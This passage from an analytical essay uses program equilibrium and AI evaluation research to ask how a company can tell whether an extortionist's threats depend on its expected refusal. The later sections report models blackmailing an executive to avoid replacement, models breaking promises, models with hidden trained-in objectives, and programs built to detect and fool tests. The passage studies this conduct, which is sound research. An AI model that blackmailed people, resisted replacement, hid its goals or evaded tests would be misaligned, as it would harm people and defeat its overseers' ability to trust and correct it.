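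Ordinary borrowers did imitate the planted ones. They mostly repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more as the end approached, as the theory predicts, but they repaid for longer and more often than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could account for this by assuming that lenders arrived already believing that 17% of the ordinary borrowers would also prefer to repay. Schmidt reports that roughly the same figure fitted the sessions with no planted borrowers.

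Camerer and Weigelt calculated the 17% estimate from a small part of the data, the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. Schmidt used all the rounds and found that beliefs of this kind could explain the results of a given design fairly well, but that the size of the belief varied between designs. Schmidt also describes a later experiment that reduced the borrowers' gain from defaulting. In theory, borrowers should have behaved as before and lenders should have lent less often, but neither prediction held.

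Lenders were not very good at detecting ordinary borrowers. Before the first default they had little evidence, since both kinds of borrower were repaying. According to the theory, a default should have made them certain that the borrower was ordinary, yet some lent again.

The chain-store game is closer to a threat. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran it with one monopolist and a series of eight entrants. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, although each fight cost them money. They did so whether or not the experimenters had planted any strong monopolists. Even a shipping company that knew there were no blind committers would therefore have to expect adversaries who act like them.

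Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's bargaining model in 2015 with planted players who stuck to a fixed demand. Their subjects copied the planted demands, as the model predicts, but made aggressive demands too often and held out too long before agreeing. Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*. Men were more likely than women to imitate obstinate types when nobody knew the other side's gender, but the difference disappeared when they did know. The rate of imitation, which determines how much a company can learn from a record, therefore depends on who the adversaries are and what they know about their targets, so a company can't simply take the rate from a laboratory.

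### Leaders who seem mad

Heads of government sometimes try to look irrational. If H. R. Haldeman's account is right, Richard Nixon did this deliberately. Haldeman, who was Nixon's chief of staff, said Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, and called this the madman theory.

In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus uses news reports to measure how far people saw particular leaders as mad, and compares this with how well the leaders did in disputes. She finds that a reputation for madness makes it harder to deter challenges. In crises already under way, the reputation sometimes hurts and may help under certain conditions. Joshua Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), which reports five survey experiments, is more favorable to the idea that seeming mad helps a leader. Apparent madness gave a leader a limited advantage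 over foreign adversaries, but it hurt the leader considerably in politics at home.

Both kinds of evidence have problems. Leaders usually come to seem mad by doing things like starting wars or breaking agreements, and those acts make enemies who would challenge them anyway. Foreign newspapers may also be quick to call a hostile leader mad. Survey experiments avoid these problems because the researcher decides how the leader appears, but the people answering are not under threat. Both studies test whether seeming mad makes threats more effective, not whether the leader would have threatened a country that was certain to resist.

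### Whom kidnappers choose

Kidnappings of Americans are a real-world record of threats against a government known to refuse ransom. New America's totals, given earlier, can't show whether kidnappers avoid Americans, because the totals don't account for how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. A fair test would compare the rates at which those people were kidnapped, by nationality.

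Suppose 10,000 Americans and 5,000 Italians work in a dangerous region, and kidnappers seize 20 of the Americans (0.2%) and 40 of the Italians (0.8%). Suppose also that blind kidnappers seize both nationalities at the same rate, while responsive ones avoid Americans entirely. Then blind kidnappers took all 20 Americans and 10 of the 40 Italians. The other 30 Italian victims would have been safe if their government had been known to refuse ransoms.

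Real kidnappings fit these assumptions badly. Kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality before the kidnapping. They may want publicity or a prisoner exchange instead of money, so refusing to pay ransom doesn't deny them everything they want. Families and employers sometimes pay when governments won't. Americans may take more precautions than other foreigners, which would make kidnappers look more responsive to policy than they are. The estimate by Brandt and colleagues, which follows groups of countries over time, avoids some of these difficulties, but it measures the number of kidnappings, not how kidnappers choose among foreigners.

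The shipping company could make the same comparison within its own industry. If 1% of known refusers and 20% of known payers receive an extortion demand in a year, about one in twenty of the demands sent to payers would have come even if those firms were known to refuse. The company could estimate the share of blind committers this way, instead of assuming it is 5% as the earlier model did. The estimate assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, but firms that never pay may also have better security or less to hide, and may not report every threat they ignore. It also assumes that extortionists know which firms pay. If they don't, they will threaten both groups equally often and will look like blind committers, even if they would all stop once most firms no longer paid.

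## Reading or simulating the adversary's program

Past encounters rarely show how an extortionist would have treated the shipping company if it were known to refuse. But if a program chose the targets, the company may be able to find out. Suppose the police seize a server and give the company that program. The company can then run it on a description of a firm that never pays and see whether it makes a threat. The program counting down to noon on Friday would not help, since it only waits for money.

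### Programs that read each other

Game theorists call this kind of situation a program game. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the main solution concept, program equilibrium, in 2004, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the basic trick to papers from the 1980s.

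The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary players both defect. But suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Both programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

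*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a sturdier program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Critch put a version of this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and without a hint all of them got it wrong at first. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate itself, so P would be true. The system can prove this conditional from FairBot's code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

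FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would get it 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots meet both conditions.

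PrudentBot therefore already tests for unconditional behavior, and it needs a third program to do so. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this logical type that considers only how its opponent treats it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it can't tell them apart. The company has the same difficulty distinguishing a responsive threatener from a blind committer when both have already threatened it.

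Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could have mutated and put you in the hospital but didn't, so in the game's terms it has cooperated with you. Nobody thinks this is a reason to return the favor by spreading it. They add that if the virus could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it. They care about whether the other side's action depends on a prediction, which is also what matters about a threat.

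### A test with two stand-ins

The company can build a similar check. Suppose the adversary's program takes a target's program as input and returns either THREATEN or LEAVE ALONE. The company runs it on `always_pays`, a stand-in that yields to every threat, and on `never_pays`, a stand-in that refuses every threat.

| Against `always_pays` | Against `never_pays` | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
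| Threatens | Leaves alone | A responsive threatener, so refuse |
| Threatens | Threatens | A blind committer, so pay if paying prevents the harm |
| Leaves alone | Threatens | An adversary that singles out refusers, so a habit of refusing attracts it |
| Leaves alone | Leaves alone | The test has failed, since this program did threaten the company |

The third result could come from a program whose author wants to make an example of firms that resist. The threat depends on the predicted response, but a predicted refusal makes the threat more likely, so the company does better if it is known to pay. The fourth result means that either the program reacted to something about the company that neither stand-in shares, or this isn't the program that sent the threat.

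The stand-ins should resemble the company in everything except how they respond to threats. If the program looks up a target's revenue or insurance, both stand-ins need the company's figures. Otherwise the program might leave `never_pays` alone because it looks poor.

Here are two simple adversaries:

```
careful(target):
    if target(careful) == PAY:
        return THREATEN
    return LEAVE ALONE

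blanket(target):
    return THREATEN
```

The program `careful` runs the target's program to see how it would answer, and threatens only if the answer is PAY. It therefore threatens `always_pays` and leaves `never_pays` alone. The program `blanket` never looks at the target and threatens both. The company could automate its own decision in the same way:

```
sorter(adversary):
    if adversary(never_pays) == THREATEN:
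        return PAY
    return REFUSE
```

Against a company that uses `sorter`, `careful` runs `sorter`, which runs `careful` against `never_pays` and gets LEAVE ALONE. So `sorter` returns REFUSE, and `careful` leaves the company alone. Against `blanket`, `sorter` pays 10 and avoids a loss of 100.

When a program acts partly at random, running it once against each stand-in proves little. Oesterheld adapts PrudentBot to such opponents by having it check that they defect against DefectBot with at least a certain probability. The company can compare how often the adversary's program threatens each stand-in. Suppose it threatens `always_pays` in 900 of 1,000 runs and `never_pays` in 20 of 1,000. A known payer would lose 9 on average and a known refuser 2, so refusing is the better policy. If the program threatened `never_pays` 300 times, a refuser would lose 30 on average and paying would be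 better, even though the threats clearly depend partly on the predicted response.

The test can also miss an adversary that responds only to targets as a group. The extortionist whose scheme needs more than 50 payers out of 1,000 would carry on if `never_pays` replaced one company, so the threat would seem not to depend on how targets were expected to respond. To detect the dependence, the company would have to replace most of the 1,000 targets with `never_pays` at once.

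### Programs too complex to analyze

It is easy to see what `careful` and `blanket` do, but no method works for every program. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioral property, unless every program has it or none does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) lists this among the main practical obstacles to program equilibrium. Running the program against the stand-ins partly avoids the problem, because the company needs only two answers, not a proof about every input. But if the program is still running against `never_pays` when the deadline arrives, the company has learned nothing.

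A cruder check is sometimes enough. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) check whether a program ever accesses its private random numbers, because no procedure can always determine whether its output depends on them. The company can likewise check whether the adversary's program ever accesses information about how a target responds to threats. If it doesn't, as with `blanket`, the program's choice can't depend on that information. If it does, the choice may or may not depend on it. The check can also miss dependence introduced before the program runs, for instance if the program works through a list of likely payers that somebody else compiled.

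Programs that rely on proofs have to stop searching at some point. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If CUPOD considers only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, a program that always defects, because even the obvious proof is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

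A program's default action when its search fails can matter more than how long it searches. DUPOC, the mirror image of CUPOD, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the two meet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for a specific proof system, in which DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates however long both are allowed to search. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

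The trusting program loses to an opponent with exactly the same reasoning power. A company that pays whenever its analysis is inconclusive is similarly vulnerable, because an extortionist can make a program as convoluted as they like. The company should therefore refuse by default, even though it will then refuse some blind committers whose programs are just badly written.

But refusal by default can be hard for the adversary to verify. Suppose the company refuses unless it finds a proof that the adversary would threaten `never_pays`, and the adversary threatens unless it finds a proof that the company will refuse. The adversary would not threaten `never_pays`, so the company's search fails and it refuses. To foresee this, the adversary has to prove that the company's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than any proof the search covers.

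The argument uses a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The search must fail, since finding such a proof would make it false, so the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure short enough for the same search to find, this program would find a proof that it defects and would therefore cooperate, contradicting the previous result. In many particular cases, whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open problem in logic.

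If the adversary can't find the proof, it threatens, the company refuses, and both suffer the worst outcome. The company can reduce this risk by making its refusal easy to predict. For example, it could first look for a proof that the adversary leaves refusers alone and refuse as soon as it finds one. The adversary then only has to show that this search succeeds, which is usually much easier.

The same problem affects PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues let it use a stronger logical system to prove that its opponent's search would fail, but a program with a fixed limit on proof length can't do this. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with such a limit and found that whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on the open problem. A company that has the adversary's code would usually do better to run the code against a stand-in than to try to prove what it would do.

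### Simulations that never end

If two programs each begin by simulating the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes. The stand-ins mostly avoid this because `never_pays` doesn't simulate any other program. But the loop returns if the extortionist's program runs a stored copy of the company's real program instead of the stand-in, because the company's program then runs the extortionist's program again.

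The epsilon-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, solves this for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates without looking at its opponent with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each run starts another until one cooperates without looking. Every level above copies that result, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. ε can't be too large, because a defector can exploit unconditional cooperation. With Oesterheld's payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 for a lone defector), defecting against this program earns 1 + 3ε on average, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation when ε is above two thirds.

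The company could likewise refuse 5% of the time without simulating anyone. Suppose the extortionist's program threatens only if its stored copy of the company pays. At some level the company refuses without simulating, so the extortionist's program returns LEAVE ALONE, the company's program one level up refuses too, and so on up to the top level. If the company instead paid 5% of the time without simulating, the extortionist would threaten and the company would pay at every level. Refusing is clearly better, and it adds only about 0.2 to the loss per encounter in the earlier model, because the company wrongly refuses 5% of blind committers.

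This remedy fails with three or more players. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the total can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. Companies that wanted to coordinate their refusals this way would need a source of randomness they all trusted.

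### Adversaries that recognize the test

An extortionist who knows about the test can add a line to `careful` that makes it threaten any target whose code is exactly `never_pays`. The program then looks blind, so `sorter` pays it, even though the program still avoids real companies that refuse to pay.

This disguise is much cheaper than building a record of threats against known refusers, because each of those threats costs the extortionist 5, while threatening a simulated refuser costs nothing. The disguise becomes expensive only if real companies use the same code as the stand-in. If 100 firms ran `never_pays`, the extra line would make the extortionist threaten all of them and lose 500.

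Duclaux and colleagues point out that, in general, if an observer sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's author can change its behavior on every other input without the observer noticing. They prove that if both players can make such changes, the program game has the same stable outcomes as the ordinary game, ignoring randomized strategies, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

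Testing works better when the program can't distinguish a test from a real encounter. The programs that Cooper and colleagues design can't detect how many levels of simulation lie above them, so they can't detect whether they are being simulated. The company could get part of this benefit by making many stand-ins from its own software, changing only the response to threats and keeping the modified versions private. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, expect the difference between simulation and reality to become harder to hide as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable. Reading the code also helps, since a line that singles out `never_pays` is suspicious whatever the test results.

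Kovařík and colleagues also warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. An extortionist who wants to look blind can easily send the company a copy of `blanket`. Code that the police seized without warning is better evidence than code the adversary volunteered, but the company should still check that it produced this threat, for example by running it on the company's data as they stood when the threat was made and seeing whether it returns the same demand.

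### When the power to simulate backfires

Kovařík and colleagues ask whether players are better off when one of them can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 that an AI company's program could manage for her. If the program is honest, she and the company split a profit of $50,000. If it cheats, the company takes all $150,000. If she has no way to check the program, she keeps her money in the bank.

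If Alice can simulate the program for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the program cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six, otherwise trusting it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating has to remain, because if the program never cheated, Alice would stop paying to check. If simulation cost only $1,000, she would simulate just as often, but the program would cheat only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players. By analogy, cheap inspection would make disguised extortion programs rarer without eliminating them.

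Simulation can also hurt both players. For example, two people could start a business together, after which the first would lock up their share of the profits with a password. If the second could simulate the first's choice of password, they would steal the money. The first would foresee this and never start the business.

More surprisingly, free and optional simulation can hurt the player who has it. Kovařík and colleagues give a small game with these payoffs, in which the row player can simulate the column player:

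| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the only equilibrium is Down and Left, and the row player gets 2. With simulation, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with Up. The row player then gets only 1.

Threats have the same structure. Kovařík and colleagues mention a threat game among those in which each player has an equilibrium that favors them. If simulation is so easy that a player always uses it, the equilibrium that favors that player disappears. The shipping company and the extortionist are therefore each better off having their own program read than reading the other's. If the company will read the extortionist's program and choose the best response, and the extortionist knows this, the extortionist should write `blanket`, and the company will pay. If the extortionist reads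 the company's program instead, the company should submit `never_pays`, and the extortionist will leave it alone.

This analysis assumes that a player who simulates always chooses the best response to what it finds. A company that refuses whatever it reads doesn't fit this assumption, but `sorter` does. If the extortionist knows that the company uses `sorter`, `blanket` earns 10 and `careful` earns nothing, so a calculating extortionist writes `blanket`, the blind program. The two-stand-in test describes the program correctly but doesn't reveal the calculation that led the extortionist to write it.

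Program equilibrium doesn't determine which side gives in. Tennenholtz proved that equilibria of program games can produce any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as it could ensure if the others did their worst. That minimum is −10 for the company, since it can always pay, and 0 for the extortionist. So the company may be left alone (0 for each), as happens with `never_pays` and `careful`, or successfully extorted (−10 and +10), as happens with `sorter` and `blanket`.

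### Partial views of a program

The company will often know something about a program without having its code. It might know which criminal group uses the program, or have a few records of how it behaved. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial transparency by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program cooperates if there is a high enough probability that it faces one it would cooperate with.

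The study used eight programs and varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a signal removed. When programs needed 80% confidence to cooperate, every equilibrium led to mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed only 50% confidence, the threshold was 14% for a signal based on behavior and 7% for one based on the text of the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. These sharp thresholds depend on assuming that certain proofs don't fit within the search limits. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no single threshold for it.

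The experiments don't include threats, so it would be a mistake to apply their percentages here. The theorem about undetectable changes is more useful. If an extortionist could swap `blanket` for `careful` without changing anything the company sees, the company can't treat the two differently, however much else it knows. The programming language, the author's name or the encryption method might distinguish the program from almost all others already in circulation, but an author can change how the program chooses its targets without changing any of these.

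### How well language models read strategic code

A company without expert programmers might ask a language model to read the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this skill in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 strategies that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model read each strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to get the right answer.

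To stop models from relying on names such as "Tit for Tat", the researchers removed all comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models tested, was right on 88% of the strategies in the first version and 84.2% in the harder one. Models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

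The models had to predict cooperation with a single opponent, which corresponds to running only one of the two stand-ins. To judge whether a threat depends on the target's expected response, a model has to be right about both. If it were right 88% of the time on each, and its errors were independent, it would get both right about 77% of the time. Errors on the same program are probably correlated, which would raise that figure. But the SPARC strategies weren't written to mislead a reader, and an extortionist's program might be.

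Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner separately studied programs written by models that were told to deceive when it helped, including through how the code looked. The opponent could read the previous round's code before writing its own for the next. The deceptive programs didn't do much better than their opponents. But all the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, so this doesn't show how a weaker model would fare at reading the code.

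Language models have improved a lot since o4-mini. Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models to write most of a formal analysis of programs like DUPOC and CUPOD, about 159,000 lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The analysis settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on the open problem about proof lengths. Because Lean checks each step, nobody has to trust the model's reading of the code. A company could ask for a similar proof that a program threatens targets who would pay and leaves alone those who would refuse, if the program is simple enough to have one.

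## Examining the weights and outputs of AI models

The extortionist may have used a language model instead of a written program to choose the targets. If the police seize it, the company gets the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, set by training, that turn an input text into an output text. An engineer can read `careful` and `blanket` and see whether either program has a line that consults the target. The weights contain no such line, and whatever makes the model threaten one company and spare another is spread across many of the numbers.

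With the weights, the company can still do two things it can't do with a human extortionist. It can run the model thousands of times on situations it designs, and it can record the model's internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word.

The company must first check that it has the right model. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, shows whether two copies of the weights are identical, but the company needs the hash of the copy that sent the threat. If the extortionist rented the model, only the provider can supply that hash. An earlier version of the model may be a poor substitute. The blog post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that further training on games against a copy of itself moved the model Kimi toward CDT. Similar training could also change how a model reacts to a predicted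 refusal.

### Changing only the expected response

To run a dependence test, the company builds two versions of the situation in which the model made the threat, with the same files and instructions. In one version, an old letter shows that the company paid every blackmailer who approached it, and in the other, the letter shows that it refused them all. A responsive threatener will threaten mainly in the first version, while a blind committer will threaten in both. This works like the test with two stand-ins, except that a sentence about the company replaces the company's program.

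The company has to decide what counts as a threat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses an AI judge that counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will leak the information unless they comply. A model that simply reports an employee's affair to the boss has not blackmailed anyone. The company should count such cases separately, because a model that expects a refusal might publish the records immediately instead of making a threat, in which case refusing would have prevented the threat but not the harm.

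The test also needs enough runs. Suppose the model threatens the paying company in 20% of runs. Refusing is the better policy only if the model threatens the refusing company in less than 2% of runs. If there are no threats in 100 runs with the refusing company, the true rate could still be about 3%, so the test needs roughly 150 runs without a threat to show that the rate is below 2%.

A finer version of the test includes a stated chance that the target will pay. With the earlier payoffs, a calculating extortionist starts making threats once that chance passes one third. If the model's threats jump near that point as the company raises the stated chance, the model is probably calculating, while a flat rate suggests a blind committer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect clearer results from stronger models. It inferred models' beliefs and compared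 them with their decisions. Weak models' choices followed their beliefs only loosely, while strong models came closer to acting whenever a belief passed a threshold. A weak model whose threats rise only gradually with the stated chance could therefore still be a responsive threatener that reasons badly.

Results from other situations are at best a rough guide to how a model will behave in a new one. Za, Panos and Cuhel studied seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. They used 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast a model's behavior in new ones, and explained about half of the variation on average. Different families of models also reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so the company can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

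### Guaranteeing the payment

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead varies whether an outcome is guaranteed. Under its definition, roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

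The test doesn't require knowing the agent's goals in advance. Ward and colleagues apply it to software that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the software, it still headed for the far end, so its apparent goal of getting the coin was not enough to explain what it did. Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4, a language model, to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

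In the shipping company case, the equivalent is to tell the model that it will receive the 10 whether or not it makes a threat. This could distinguish the two extortionists who behaved the same way earlier, because the one who mainly wanted the money would stop making threats once it was guaranteed, while the one who mainly wanted to frighten the directors would continue.

A model can intend to be paid without its threats depending on how it expects the target to respond. It may want the money, and stop once it has it, but never consider whether a particular company will pay. It would then also threaten companies known to refuse. But Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can influence, so a model that is certain a company will refuse and threatens it anyway can't be doing so to get paid. The company should then look for another motive, an order from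 the extortionist, or a failure by the model to use what it knows.

A case from Ward and colleagues shows how easily the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have tipped the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, which was all the test needed it to do.

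The two letters in the company's test carry the same risk. If only the second contains the word "blackmail", the model may hold back because the word names what it is about to do, and the company will mistake this for a response to the expected refusal. Both letters should use the same loaded words, and the company should repeat the test with several phrasings. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) partly does this by building sets of test cases from Ward and colleagues' definition to check whether a model shows the same intentions consistently.

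### What the blackmail experiments varied

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a blog post that extends the work to smaller models, describes the set-up, in which the model played an assistant called Alex with access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the executive who was about to shut Alex down was having an affair. According to LawAI, five leading models from five companies chose blackmail in 79% to 96% of cases.

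Neither these experiments nor the follow-ups discussed here varied how the executive was likely to respond to blackmail, so a rate of 96% is compatible with either kind of adversary. A responsive threatener would expect the threat to work because the executive had a secret to protect, and a blind committer would make the threat regardless of the expected response. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the models to choose between failure and harm (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

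*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* did vary the model's own situation, separating two pressures on Alex: a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction, and the plan to replace it. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

| Pressure on the model | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and replacement | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
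| Replacement only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows that changing a few facts in the emails can make the threats disappear, and a dependence test needs this kind of sensitivity. The instructions also mattered. With the same weights, Ministral 8B blackmailed the executive in 8% of runs when its instructions included a line about human safety, and in 68% when they permitted every strategy. The company therefore needs the extortionist's instructions as well as the model. If those instructions were to threaten every firm on a list, the model may behave like a blind committer regardless of what it would have done by itself, and the company would again have to ask how the extortionist drew up the list.

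A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, tested 22 models under up to five sets of instructions. DeepSeek Chat, one of the 22, blackmailed the executive in 24% of runs when replacement was the only pressure. *TrustMI* (2026) reran the scenario on six models and varied the goal, the threat to the model and how far the model trusted its user, which it changed by altering the model's internal activity. *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* comes closer to testing whether a threat depends on the expected response, because it puts a model in charge of other AI systems that don't comply and records whether it coerces them. But the manager may still expect a threat to work on a subordinate that has refused once.

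The missing experiment would add one email, which could show that a blackmailer had approached the executive before and that the executive had gone straight to the police.

### Whether models forecast each other

A company's refusal can deter a model only if the model foresees it. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, a 2025 research note by Chan, takes up the general problem for agents that influence each other without communicating. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post whose main example is GPT-5, accepts that the post shows superrational tendencies, meaning that a model cooperates because it expects similar reasoners to do the same. The commenter doubts that these tendencies are enough for cooperation between different models, which also takes other, possibly quite advanced, abilities. Without them, a model that expects others to reason as it does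 may get exploited, and the commenter sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. A target takes a similar risk if it refuses because it trusts the adversary to foresee the refusal.

Za and colleagues found that models cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves. Cooperation depended on the apparent link between the two sides' choices. This is mildly encouraging for a company that wants a model to take its policy into account, because the company doesn't need to resemble the model. But it still has to give the model good evidence of what it will do.

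The company might look for a forecast of its refusal in the model's internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looked for the opponent's strategy in models' internal activity as they chose moves in simple games. It used probes, which are small programs trained to read one particular fact from that activity. It reports that models' beliefs don't always match what they observe, and that their actions don't always follow from their beliefs. So finding a forecast of refusal would show that the information was present, but not that the threat depended on it. To test that, the company has to change the forecast and see whether the model still makes the threat.

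### What a model's promises are worth

The company could also ask the model whether it will publish the records regardless, but *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) suggests that the answer would be weak evidence of what it would do. The study tested nine models in six games. Each model learned which move it had publicly announced, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose its real move in private. In one game, a volunteer gets nothing, everyone else gets $1 if at least one person volunteers, and everyone loses $5 if nobody does. A model that has promised to volunteer can therefore gain $1 by backing out if someone else has promised too.

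The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with individual models ranging from 29.4% to 68.2%. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

Shi and colleagues also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed little or no recognition that they were breaking a promise. So a model that tells the company it will publish no matter what happens may be neither lying nor committed to publishing, and its stated reasoning may not reveal whether it will publish.

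The design probably makes models look less reliable than they are, because the researchers assigned the promises, told the models to maximize their own payouts and set no penalty for breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. But a model that could choose its own promise might pick one it had a reason to keep. The result also concerns models that can still change course, and a model's unreliability no longer matters once it has started a program that nobody can stop.

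### Audits for hidden objectives

An extortionist can train a model to hide how it picks targets. Researchers study this problem by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that exploited flaws in how its trainers scored it, and three of four human teams found the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate.

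*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors and not to admit to it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses about the model's behavior, and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using a second model to generate many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well. One that was meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. Success also depended heavily on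 how the suspect model had been trained. On the most resistant group of models, the average across all tools was only 22.2%.

The shipping company's task is easier in one respect. It already suspects that the model spares firms that never pay, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a guess was easier than coming up with the right one. In one of the 14 behaviors, which had a similar form, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and no tool that used internal activity helped. But another tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, and they wrote users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then knew what to test and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

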